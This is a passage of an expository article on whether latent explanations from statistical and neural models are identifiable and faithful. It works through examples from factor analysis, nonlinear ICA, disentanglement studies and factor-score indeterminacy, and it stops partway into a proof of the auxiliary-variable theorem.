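# Are Model-Generated Latent Explanations Identifiable and Faithful to the Data?

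## What a latent explanation is, and the questions to ask of it

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its data but that is not in the data. Psychologists explain questionnaire answers by an unobserved trait such as extraversion, and text analysts explain word counts by unobserved topics. Neural networks now produce such variables in very large numbers, mostly as a by-product of learning to predict. A latent explanation is a set of latent variables, with their relations to the data, offered as the reason the data are as they are. One can ask whether the evidence supports only that explanation or would support a different one equally well, and whether the explanation is true and what it is true of.

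The question is urgent because people want to rely on trained models for answers they cannot check themselves, such as a diagnosis or an assessment of another AI system's safety. An answer that comes with a reason is easier to trust, but that trust is misplaced if many incompatible reasons could have accompanied the same answer.

### A late train

A predictor is a trained model that assigns probabilities to observations or statements. Here is a very small one. A commuter's train is late on 26 mornings out of 100, and she accounts for this by signal faults, which she cannot see from the platform. Her model puts a fault on 20% of mornings. With a fault the train is late 90% of the time, and without one 10% of the time. So

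p(late) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Write x for the observation and z for the latent variable, and the general form is

p(x) = Σ_z p(z) p(x|z),

a sum over every value that z can take. The term p(z) is the prior, the probability of each latent value before anyone looks at the train. The term p(x|z), taken as a function of z for the x that occurred, is the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x), the probability of each latent value once the observation is in. On a late morning the commuter's posterior for a fault is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. This is the number people have in mind when they say that the fault "explains" the delay.

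Modern models have the same structure, but their latent variables are usually continuous, so an integral replaces the sum. A neural network called the decoder serves as the mixing function, which turns latent variables into observations.

Latent explanations come in three kinds. The first is the coordinates of a learned representation. For example, a variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress each observation into a few numbers (z) and rebuild the observation from them. The second is features or circuits that researchers extract from a trained network with tools such as sparse autoencoders. These mainly explain the network's behaviour, and explain the world only indirectly. The third is hypotheses stated in words, such as "there was a signal fault", where the latent variable is whether the statement is true. The Scientist AI design, a proposal for a predictor that explains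 data without pursuing goals, depends on variables like these. The wording of each hypothesis already names its variable, but the predictor may use the statement to mean something else.

### When the data leave a choice

Other numbers fit as well as the commuter's. Her neighbour believes that faults occur on half of all mornings and delay the train 42% of the time, and that the train is late on 10% of mornings without a fault. The probability of a late train is then 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.26, the same as the commuter's. No record of late and punctual trains, however long, will favour either of them. Yet on a late morning the neighbour's posterior for a fault is 81%, while the commuter's is 69%.

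Two models of this kind are observationally equivalent. Let θ stand for everything that specifies a model, its prior and its likelihood together. Then θ and θ′ are observationally equivalent when p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for every possible x. A family of models is identifiable when this never happens to two different members:

p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for all x ⟹ θ = θ′.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, state the condition in this form and point out that deep latent variable models very rarely meet it. In general, fitting such a model guarantees only the correct p(x), not the correct prior or posterior. They therefore use a weaker notion. A family is identifiable up to an equivalence relation ~ when observational equivalence implies θ ~ θ′, so the data determine a class of equivalent explanations but not which one in the class is correct. Xi and Bloem-Reddy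 (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, call the strict property strong identifiability and the looser one weak identifiability. Both describe what infinite data would determine, so collecting more of the same data does not remove the remaining ambiguity.

Assumptions can narrow the class of explanations that fit the data equally well. If the commuter and her neighbour both accept the 90% and the 10%, the fault rate π has to satisfy 0.1 + 0.8π = 0.26, so it must be 20%. Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved a general result for reparametrizations, which are changes of latent variables that leave every prediction the same. They assume that no permitted mixing function sends two latent values to the same observation, and that all permitted mixing functions have the same range. A change of latent variables is then undetectable exactly when it turns one permitted prior into another and is equivalent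 to decoding with one permitted mixing function and then inverting another. Each restriction on the priors or the mixing functions can make one of these conditions harder to meet, and so narrow the class.

### What survives, from narrow classes to wide ones

How much a remaining ambiguity matters depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. Xi and Bloem-Reddy propose imagining two laboratories that fit the same data and get different but observationally equivalent models. A conclusion is safe if both laboratories must reach it.

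The narrowest class in common use allows permutation and scaling, so each z′ᵢ is one of the first laboratory's variables multiplied by a non-zero constant. The variables never mix, so an interpreter can say what a single variable tracks and that one case has twice the value of another. The numbering, unit and sign are arbitrary. This already rules out the common practice of moving one latent variable by a fixed amount, decoding the result and presenting the change as the variable's meaning. A step of one unit in the first laboratory's space may be a step of three in the second's. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that the two laboratories will not in general see the same change unless their latent spaces differ only by a translation.

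The next kind of ambiguity applies a separate invertible function to each variable, z′ᵢ = hᵢ(zⱼ), and again shuffles the order. An interpreter can still name the variables and, if the functions are continuous, rank cases along each of them, though the ranking may be reversed. The interpreter can no longer compare the gaps between cases, because hᵢ may stretch one part of the range and squeeze another. Applying invertible functions to two variables separately doesn't change whether they are statistically independent, and that is enough for one method of causal discovery. If an observed X₁ causes X₂ and not the reverse, X₁ is independent of the second latent component, and the laboratories will agree on whether this independence holds.

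*Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues, 2021) reaches this class for data with suitable structure in time or space. Other theorems give mixed results, as in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), where one group of variables is recoverable individually and another only as a block, up to an invertible function of the whole block. The interpreter can then say what the block is about but has no basis for assigning roles to the variables in it. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) treats individual recovery as the special case in which every block has size one.

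Under an invertible linear map, z′ = Az, each new coordinate can be a weighted blend of all the old ones, so names for single coordinates become useless. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model in which one latent variable tracks speech and another tracks music, while an equally good solution spreads both over several coordinates. But the map preserves straight lines and midpoints, and if a flat boundary separates two groups of cases in z, a flat boundary also separates them in z′. Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that a linear ambiguity (with an offset) is harmless for sorting cases into two categories, but that editing a single piece of knowledge in a language model requires recovering variables individually. They suggest that steering a model's behaviour may require recovering only the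 right block of variables.

The scale is only partly ordered here, because linear maps and maps that apply a separate function to each variable form two classes, and neither contains the other. Cubing each coordinate acts on each variable separately but is not linear, and rotating two coordinates by 45 degrees is linear but mixes them. Both classes contain permutation and scaling, and both lie inside the widest class.

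That class allows any invertible map. Flat boundaries and midpoints can now be lost, as the names were. Only the total information is certain to remain, meaning that two cases that share a latent code in one laboratory also share one in the other. For example, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, trained models from scratch several times on measurements of gene activity in cells. The clusters were much alike each time, but the distances between them changed considerably from run to run, so a biologist could not rely on those distances to infer relationships between cell types.

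They instead measure distance in the data space. They decode every point along a path between two latent points and measure the length of the resulting curve. The distance between the two points is the length of the shortest such curve. A reparametrization changes the coordinates of the path but not the decoded curve, so the laboratories get the same distance. The proof requires smooth decoders that never map two latent points to the same output and that all produce the same surface, and the distances depend on the metric chosen for the data space. The result still identifies distances, angles and volumes in a class of models that looks hopeless, but it doesn't identify any variable that anyone could name.

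### Faithful to the data, faithful to the predictor

An explanation is faithful to the data when its claims are true of the process that produced the data, including under new conditions. It is faithful to the predictor when it correctly describes what determined the predictor's output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, made a similar distinction between methods that divide credit for a prediction among its inputs. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One method breaks the correlations between inputs, and it gave body mass index no credit. Another preserves them, and it gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with inputs the model did use. Chen and colleagues think each method is right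 for some purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to, while a biologist cares about the organism and hardly at all about the model. Their "true to the data" is weaker than faithfulness to the data as defined above, since it requires only that an explanation reflect correlations in the data, which may not hold in another data set.

Researchers who explain language models generally use "faithfulness" to mean faithfulness to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), argued that it should be treated as a matter of degree and kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts an explanation as faithful if it matches the one already embodied in the network's internals. *Benchmarking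 Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same answer in a different way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because researchers have to rely on proxies whose results vary from model to model and task to task.

A medical case shows the two kinds of faithfulness coming apart. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 from chest radiographs. The output depended partly on the laterality marker, the label that shows which side of the patient is which. When the researchers exchanged the markers of a positive and a negative image, the output shifted much more than when they exchanged equally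 large patches chosen at random. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers gave the source away. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. Now imagine a patient whose infection really has clouded the lungs, and four explanations of a positive result:

| What the output depended on | Explanation offered | Faithful to the data | Faithful to the predictor |
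|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy lungs | "The lungs are cloudy" | Yes | Yes |
| The marker | "The marker resembles those on positive images" | No | Yes |
| The marker | "The lungs are cloudy" | Yes | No |
| The marker | "The collarbone is unusually thick" | No | No |

The explanation that is faithful only to the predictor sounds absurd but is very useful, because it gives a doctor reason not to rely on the network. The explanation that is faithful only to the data is dangerous because its medical claims are correct, so the doctor has no reason to suspect the network until it is used at another hospital.

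Oh and Jin argue that the gap between explaining a predictor and explaining the phenomenon remains even when the predictor is perfectly accurate. Suppose two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one has the same internal structure as the phenomenon. Each model's inner workings can be explained perfectly correctly, yet only one of those explanations also describes the phenomenon. Neither accuracy nor faithfulness to the predictor can show which one. Finding out requires established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

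### Unique, meaningful and faithful

An explanation can be unique, meaningful or faithful, where "meaningful" means that a person can attach a usable concept to it. These properties are independent of one another, as small examples can show, but people often treat an explanation that has one of them as if it had the others.

The commuter who assumes 90% and 10% gets a unique fault rate of 20%, but that rate is false if the real cause of the delays is a shortage of drivers. Uniqueness also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is meaningful. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that provably recovers whatever varies between pairs of texts, up to permutation and scaling. If sentiment and topic always change together in those texts, the recovered variable corresponds to neither of them separately.

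Meaningful variables are easy to find, and they can still be a poor account of what the predictor does. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatically written descriptions of a network's features can score well even when the underlying structure is random. A predictor also doesn't have to use every meaningful variable that researchers can find in it. For example, a simple classifier can often detect a familiar property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a language model's internal activations. But Elazar and colleagues, whose experiments Joshi and colleagues cite, found no correlation between the accuracy of such classifiers and how much the model's own task depended on the property.

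An explanation can also be faithful without being unique or informative to a reader. Two surveyors can both describe a ship's position correctly, one by its distance east and north of a lighthouse and the other by its range and bearing, so neither description is unique. A complete log of the multiplications inside a network is as faithful to the predictor as an account can be, but a reader would learn little from it.

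## Why a good fit to the data does not settle the latent variables

The commuter and her neighbour disagreed about three numbers, and once they agreed on two, the third was fixed. Models with several continuous latent variables leave much more room for disagreement, because one whole set of variables can replace another without changing any prediction. Psychologists met this problem early in factor analysis, which they used to explain many test scores by a few underlying traits.

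### Two traits and a rotation

Suppose that two traits, extraversion (z₁) and anxiety (z₂), are independent, and that each has a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new variable is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (Var z₂ − Var z₁)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, this makes them independent. The rotated pair therefore has the same distribution as the original pair. The same is true for any rotation, because the joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and rotation does not change that distance.

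The scores of individual people do change. Someone at (2, 0), very extraverted and of average anxiety, moves to (1.41, −1.41), which is high on one new trait and low on the other. The questionnaire answers stay the same because the mixing function can be adjusted to undo the rotation. If an answer depended on the old traits as 0.8z₁, it depends on the new ones as 0.57z₁′ − 0.57z₂′, which gives each person the same value as before. A question that measured only extraversion now measures a blend of the two new traits. Any other angle works as well as 45 degrees, so infinitely many sets of traits fit the answers equally well.

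Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, also explain the problem by counting. Means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely. Ten observed variables have 55 distinct variances and covariances, but a linear mixing function from ten latent variables to ten observed ones has 100 coefficients, so there are too few equations to determine them.

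The trick depends on the latent variables having a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Two independent latent variables that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square, and after a 45-degree turn they fill a diamond. Near the diamond's right-hand corner, one variable is large and the other has to be close to zero, so they are no longer independent. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states the general theorem, which Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that enters both sums is Gaussian. So if the mixing is linear and invertible and at most one latent variable is Gaussian, the data determine the latent variables up to order and scale. Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this to separate, for example, the voices in a recording made with several microphones.

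### Independent latents from any data

Neural networks mix their latent variables nonlinearly, and there the guarantee fails even for non-Gaussian variables. Darmois had the essential construction in 1952. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized it in 1999, in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis: Existence and Uniqueness Results*, and *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) restates their proof. It starts from any continuous observed variables x₁, …, xₙ and manufactures independent latent variables from them:

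1. Replace x₁ by its percentile, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁). The percentile of a continuous variable is always uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace x₂ by its percentile among cases that share the same x₁, so y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁). Whatever x₁ is, y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1. Knowing y₁ therefore gives no information about y₂, and the two are independent.
3. Go on in the same way, taking the percentile of each variable among cases that agree on all the earlier ones.

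If the density is positive everywhere, every step is reversible. Running the steps backwards gives a mixing function that turns independent uniform variables into exactly the observed distribution, so the fit is perfect. The procedure does not depend on how the data were generated. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the procedure produces independent variables even when the true sources were dependent.

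In a simplified example, height and weight are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6. Starting with height, the procedure gives y₁, a person's height percentile, and y₂, the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Starting with weight, it gives the weight percentile and the height percentile among people of the same weight. Someone 2 standard deviations above average in height and 1.2 above average in weight is at the 98th percentile on the first latent variable and exactly average on the second if height comes first. If weight comes first, the same person is at the 88th and 95th percentiles. Both models reproduce the joint distribution of height and weight perfectly, but this person is unusual on only one latent variable in the first model and on both in the second.

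Changing the order gives only finitely many solutions. Transforming the observed variables before starting gives infinitely many. For instance, if we replace height with height plus some multiple of weight, each multiple leads to a different set of independent latent variables. We can also mix the finished percentiles, for example with a map that moves points around inside the unit square without making any region more or less crowded. The percentiles stay uniform and independent under such a map.

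Knowing the true distribution of each latent variable would not help either. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that one can reshape each false variable separately until its distribution matches the true one. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls one consequence absurd: if independence is the only test, any observed variable can count as one of the hidden sources, as height would in the example.

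### An impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

In the late 2010s many researchers were training variational autoencoders to find "disentangled" representations, in which each latent variable tracks one factor of an image, such as an object's colour or position. The methods learned from unlabelled images and differed mainly in the penalty they added to the training objective. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no such method can succeed in general.

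Their theorem applies to any two or more independent latent variables z with a probability density. There are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere a change in any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z). The proof extends the rotation example. It converts each latent variable to its percentile and then to the matching value on a standard bell curve, which makes the variables independent Gaussians. It then rotates them with a matrix that has no zero entries and undoes the two conversions.

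With two uniform latent variables, a case at (0.975, 0.5) becomes (1.96, 0) on the Gaussian scale. The 45-degree rotation moves it to (1.39, −1.39), and converting back gives about (0.92, 0.08). Applying the same steps to every point changes the individual values but leaves their joint distribution uniform.

A decoder that applies the inverse of f and then the original decoder generates the same images from the new variables. A method that uses only images cannot distinguish the two sets of variables, so its learned representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. In terms of Xi and Bloem-Reddy's conditions, f leaves the permitted prior unchanged, and no restriction on the decoder rules f out.

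Locatello and colleagues proved this for independent latent variables and expected a similar result for dependent ones. Gresele and colleagues note that for data without further structure, no fixed prior is enough, whether or not it is independent. This is because the percentile construction turns any continuous distribution into independent variables, which one can rotate and then convert back to the original distribution. Choosing a more realistic prior therefore doesn't solve the problem.

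The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, so the methods might still have worked on real networks and ordinary images. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models with the same architecture, one for each combination of six methods, six penalty strengths, seven data sets and 50 random seeds (which set the chance elements of a training run). The images were mostly simple ones whose true factors the researchers knew, so they could score each representation against those factors with six measures.

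The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which often led a run with a poor setting to score higher than a run with a good one.

Someone with the true labels could pick out the lucky runs, but would have little need for an unsupervised method. The researchers therefore looked for a way to choose without labels. Reconstruction error and similar quantities didn't reliably predict which representations were better, and settings that had done well elsewhere didn't help much either. A setting chosen by its score in one run did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when the data set and the measure stayed the same, but only 54.9% of the time, slightly better than chance, when both could change.

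The researchers fixed the study's settings in advance, so some methods might have done better with more tuning, and they called data sets like the ones they used "toy-like". Their larger version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covered more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions. It also found that a representation may count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

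This earlier work changed what researchers tried to prove. Locatello and colleagues had recommended studying images that come in groups or in time order, and making every assumption explicit. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) describes the two remedies that researchers now pursue, restricting the model and collecting richer data, each of which removes a premise of the impossibility argument.

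### Which premises do the work

The argument assumes that the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and that the learner has no other information.

Restricting the mixing function can be enough by itself, as linear ICA shows, but linear functions are too simple for images. In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) studied how far the restriction can be loosened before identifiability is lost, for three classes of function. Conformal maps preserve angles at every point, so near any point they act like a rotation combined with a change of size. Orthogonal maps require only that small changes in different latent variables move the observation in perpendicular directions, as changes of distance and bearing do on a map. Volume-preserving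 maps may bend and stretch space in any way that leaves volumes unchanged.

| Permitted mixing functions | What the data fix about independent latent variables |
|---|---|
| Linear | All but order and scale, if at most one is Gaussian |
| Conformal, three or more variables | All but order, sign, a shift and one common scale, if at most one is Gaussian |
| Orthogonal | Local identifiability proved; the full question left open |
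| Volume-preserving | Not identifiable, even locally |
| Any smooth invertible function | Not identifiable, even locally |

Local identifiability means roughly that one cannot move gradually from the true solution to a false one, but a false solution may still exist far away. Requiring maps to preserve volume still leaves the latent variables undetermined, even though it sounds like a serious restriction. To determine them, a restriction has to rule out the maps that mix them, which even a severe restriction can fail to do.

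Gresele and colleagues gave the orthogonal class a physical motivation. At a party, each speaker's position affects how the voice reaches the microphones, and nobody has coordinated these positions. Gresele and colleagues express this lack of fine-tuning by requiring the effects of different sources on the observations to be perpendicular. The height-first solution above violates this requirement because raising y₁ changes both height and weight, while raising y₂ changes only weight. They show that their condition rules out a large class of such constructions, but the condition may not hold in a given case.

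A different restriction limits which latent variables influence which observations. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, require each latent variable to be the only one that influences every member of some set of observed variables. They prove that, under some technical conditions, each latent variable is then recoverable up to order and a separate invertible function. An image with millions of pixels and a few dozen hidden factors has many candidate sets. But the learned model must use no more connections than the true one, so training has to reward sparsity. The condition on shared influence can also fail, as in Zheng and Zhang's example of a few speakers in a crowded room, so they also prove partial results that allow it to fail for some of the variables.

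Video, speech and most scientific measurements over time are not independent draws. In the example with two Gaussian variables, suppose that z₁ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive moments, while z₂ changes fast, with a correlation of 0.1. The rotated variables are still independent at any single moment, but the correlation between z₁′ now and z₂′ one moment earlier is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4. The true variables are uncorrelated at every delay, so time order can distinguish them from the rotated ones. If both variables had a correlation of 0.5 and otherwise changed alike, the lagged correlation would be zero and the rotation would again be undetectable. Time order therefore helps only if the latent variables have the right kind of dynamics. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, an early proof for nonlinear mixing required components with different autocorrelations, and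 later proofs rely on sufficient non-Gaussianity and dependence over time.

The last premise, that the learner has only the observations, fails when an auxiliary variable such as a class label changes the distribution of the latent variables, because the latent variables must then be independent within each label. Such assumptions can also be combined. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* that a partly sparse mixing function can make up for too few changes in the latent distribution.

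The argument still holds when measurements are noisy. In *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, McCormick (2026) proves this for latent variables that each have their own set of noisy measurements. If we relabel the values of a latent variable and adjust the description of the measuring instrument to match, the distribution of the measurements stays the same.

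### What the bias of training can and cannot settle

Practitioners can reasonably reply that although the theorems allow every smooth invertible function, nobody trains a model that treats them all alike. A given architecture and training algorithm will reach some solutions easily and others hardly ever, a preference known as an inductive bias. If this bias favours natural solutions over contrived ones, training may reach only a small part of even a very large equivalence class.

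Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies in which training variational autoencoders pushed decoders towards the orthogonal class, and they note that these networks often recover meaningful variables. Their own local result may partly explain why.

Moran and Aragam give a similar example from factor analysis. Since 1958 psychologists have used a procedure called Varimax to choose among the equivalent rotations, though for decades it had no theoretical justification. In 2023 Rohe and Zeng proved that Varimax, applied after a standard method of reducing the data to a few dimensions, recovers the factors when these have a suitable heavy-tailed distribution. Varimax turns the axes towards non-Gaussian solutions, so psychologists who used it were implicitly assuming non-Gaussian factors, and that assumption can single out the right rotation.

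That proof also shows how much the reply depends on the process that generated the data. Varimax recovers the true factors if they are heavy-tailed in the right way. If they are Gaussian, it still produces an answer, but that answer need not be the true factors. Locatello and colleagues made the same point about networks: the model needs a bias toward particular solutions, and that bias must suit the process that generated the data. An excellent fit is no evidence that the bias suits the process, because the solutions it rejects fit just as well.

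A bias can make the answer unique without making it more likely to be true. Some statisticians require the table of factor loadings to be triangular, so that the first observed variable depends only on the first factor, the second on the first two, and so on. This rules out rotated solutions, but as Moran and Aragam observe, it ties the factors to whichever variables come first. Two laboratories that list the same questions in the same order will find the same traits, but they would find different ones if they both put the questions in alphabetical order.

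In practice, networks don't always agree even that much. The models in the 2018 experiment shared an architecture, an optimizer and a range of settings, but the random seed still accounted for about two-fifths of the variance in the scores. Inductive bias explains well why unsupervised methods sometimes find the true factors, but it is a weak reason to believe that a particular run has found them unless there is independent evidence that the bias suits the data.

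### When the model is known and the scores are not

Latent values can remain undetermined even when the model is completely known. A commuter who knows that faults occur on exactly 20% of mornings is still only 69% sure of a fault on any particular late morning. Wilson in 1928 and Guttman in 1955 described a surprisingly severe form of this problem in factor analysis.

Suppose a trait f with variance 1 is measured by several questionnaire items, called indicators. Each indicator equals a multiple of f plus its own error, and the multiples and error variances are known exactly. The trait can be written as f = p + r, where p is the best linear prediction of f from the indicators and r is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with every indicator. If the indicators predict a share R² of the trait's variance, p has variance R² and r has variance 1 − R².

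Now reverse the sign of the remainder, giving f* = p − r. This variable also has variance 1. It has the same covariance with every indicator as f does, since r contributes nothing to those covariances. The multiples and the error variances therefore come out the same, and f* satisfies the model as well as f. The correlation between the two is

R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1,

and no other valid choice of remainder can make it lower. *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* describes the general case, in which one can replace the undetermined part in infinitely many ways and so produce infinitely many valid sets of scores.

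Four items that each share a fifth of their variance with the trait give R² = 0.5. The lowest possible correlation between two sets of trait scores that both satisfy the model is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the two sets can be uncorrelated. A person with p = 0.5 and r = 0.7 scores p + r = 1.2 on one set, clearly above average, and p − r = −0.2 on the other, slightly below average. Psychologists can compute only p, which correlates at 0.71 with both sets. *Score Predictor Factor Analysis* notes that people use such scores to select job applicants and assign treatments.

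Published studies come close to this case. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* examined models of mental disorder in 18-year-olds. The models had a general factor behind all symptoms, and some also had narrower factors for what the general factor left unexplained. The correlation (R, not R²) between computed scores and the factor was 0.83 to 0.89 for the general factor and 0.65 to 0.80 for the narrower ones, which the paper called acceptable. Squaring these values and applying the formula gives a minimum correlation between rival scores of 0.38 to 0.58 for the general factor and −0.15 to 0.28 for the narrower ones. At the bottom of the second range, a young person's rank on one valid set of scores is very little help in predicting their rank on another. These figures do not show whether such a factor corresponds to anything real.

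Some statisticians deny that there is a special problem here. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* follows Bartholomew and Knott, who hold that a full probability model, including a prior for the latent variables, removes the indeterminacy if there are enough suitable indicators. On this view, the model determines a posterior distribution for each person, and nobody should have expected a single number. The model does determine that posterior, but it can be wide. With Gaussian variables and R² = 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.71, compared with 1 before seeing the person's answers, so it hardly helps an employer who needs to rank two applicants.

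*Identification of Factor Scores by Regression with External Variables*, a recent paper, proposes computing each factor score from both the indicators and a set of outside criteria. This makes the scores unique, but what they measure then depends partly on which criteria are chosen, and researchers must still choose a rotation for the factors.

The more direct remedy is to ask more questions. Thirty-six items of the same quality would raise R² to 0.9 and the minimum correlation between rival scores to 0.8. Asking more people the original four questions would raise neither. But extra items won't determine the rotation of two Gaussian traits. A thousand questions about extraversion and anxiety could locate each person almost exactly in the plane of the two traits, and the data would still not show which way to draw the axes.

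## Nonlinear ICA: side information that makes latent variables recoverable

The percentile construction showed that observations alone cannot determine independent latent variables, which the ICA literature calls sources, if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. Over the past decade or so, researchers have found that a little extra information about each observation, such as when it was recorded, can be enough to recover the sources.

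### Why non-Gaussian sources help only when the mixing is linear

Most algorithms for linear ICA first rescale the data so that every direction has variance 1, which leaves only a rotation to find. They then search for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. One measure of distance from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. For a blend w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ of independent sources, with all variances equal to 1, the kurtosis is w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂, where κ₁ and κ₂ are the kurtoses of the sources. An equal blend of two uniform sources therefore has kurtosis (¼ + ¼)(−1.2) = −0.6. Because blending moves the kurtosis towards 0, the algorithm can find the sources by rotating the axes until the kurtosis is as far from 0 as possible.

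According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, this works even with Gaussian measurement noise of unknown covariance, provided no source contains an independent Gaussian part. Such a part could not be distinguished from the noise.

A nonlinear model can reshape the blend, so kurtosis no longer distinguishes a blend from a true source. For example, replacing each value of the blend with its percentile makes the blend uniform, which gives it the same excess kurtosis as a true source, −1.2.

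### Two periods with different variances

Suppose that two independent sources are both Gaussian, so that their shape is no help even in the linear case, and that the mixing turns them by 45 degrees:

x₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2,  x₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

In the first period both sources have variance 1. The covariance matrix of the observations is [[1, 0], [0, 1]], and it would be the same for any other angle. In the second period the variance of s₁ rises to 4. Each observed variable now has variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so the matrix is

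[[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]].

Its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, are (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, with stretch factors of 4 and 1. Projecting the observations onto these directions gives (x₁ + x₂)/√2 = s₁ and (x₂ − x₁)/√2 = s₂. The analyst has recovered both sources, up to order and sign, without knowing the angle.

If both variances had risen to 3, the second matrix would have been [[3, 0], [0, 3]], which stretches every direction equally and so cannot be used to find the angle. The sources' variances have to change by different factors. For any invertible linear mixing x = As, with covariance matrices C₀ and C₁ in the two periods, the columns of A are eigenvectors of C₁C₀⁻¹, and the eigenvalues are the factors by which the variances changed. If those factors all differ, which an analyst can check by computing the eigenvalues, the data determine A up to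 the order and scale of its columns. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) traces the use of such changes in linear ICA to Matsuoka, Ohya and Kawamoto in 1995.

When the factors are almost equal, the answer is still unique in principle, but finding it takes a great deal of data. With n observations from the second period and variances v₁ and v₂, sampling error typically tilts the recovered axes by about √(v₁v₂/n)/|v₁ − v₂| radians. A thousand observations give an error of 1.2 degrees when the variances are 4 and 1, but hardly constrain the angle when they are 3.1 and 3. Reducing the error to 1.2 degrees in the second case takes about two million observations.

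### The auxiliary-variable theorem

The number of the period is an auxiliary variable, u. Hyvärinen and colleagues list other candidates, including the previous observation in a time series, a class label, and the sound or text that accompanies an image. The sources must be independent of one another once u is known, but they may be dependent overall. Khemakhem and colleagues use the model

x = f(z) + ε,

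p(z|u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] exp[Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)],

where f is an invertible mixing function, ε is noise and j runs from 1 to k. The functions Tᵢⱼ and Qᵢ are the same for every u. The auxiliary variable acts only through the weights λᵢⱼ(u), and Zᵢ(u) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exponential family of distributions, which includes most of the textbook ones. For a Gaussian source with mean 0 and a changing variance σ²(u), k is 1, T(z) is z² and λ(u) is −1/(2σ²(u)). If the mean changes as well, k is 2 and the functions are z and z².

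With n latent variables, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u, numbered from u₀. The weights must vary enough across these values that the matrix L, with columns λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), λ(u₂) − λ(u₀) and so on, is invertible. Two sources with changing variances therefore need three periods, one more than in the linear case. Variances of (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) give L = [[3/8, 0], [0, 3/8]], which is invertible. Variances of (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5) give two proportional columns, so L is not invertible. But (1, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 3) give an invertible L, even though the change from (1, 1) to (3, 3) was useless by itself.

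To see why this is enough, suppose two models give the same p(x|u) for every x and u, and assign the latent values z and z̃, respectively, to the same observation.

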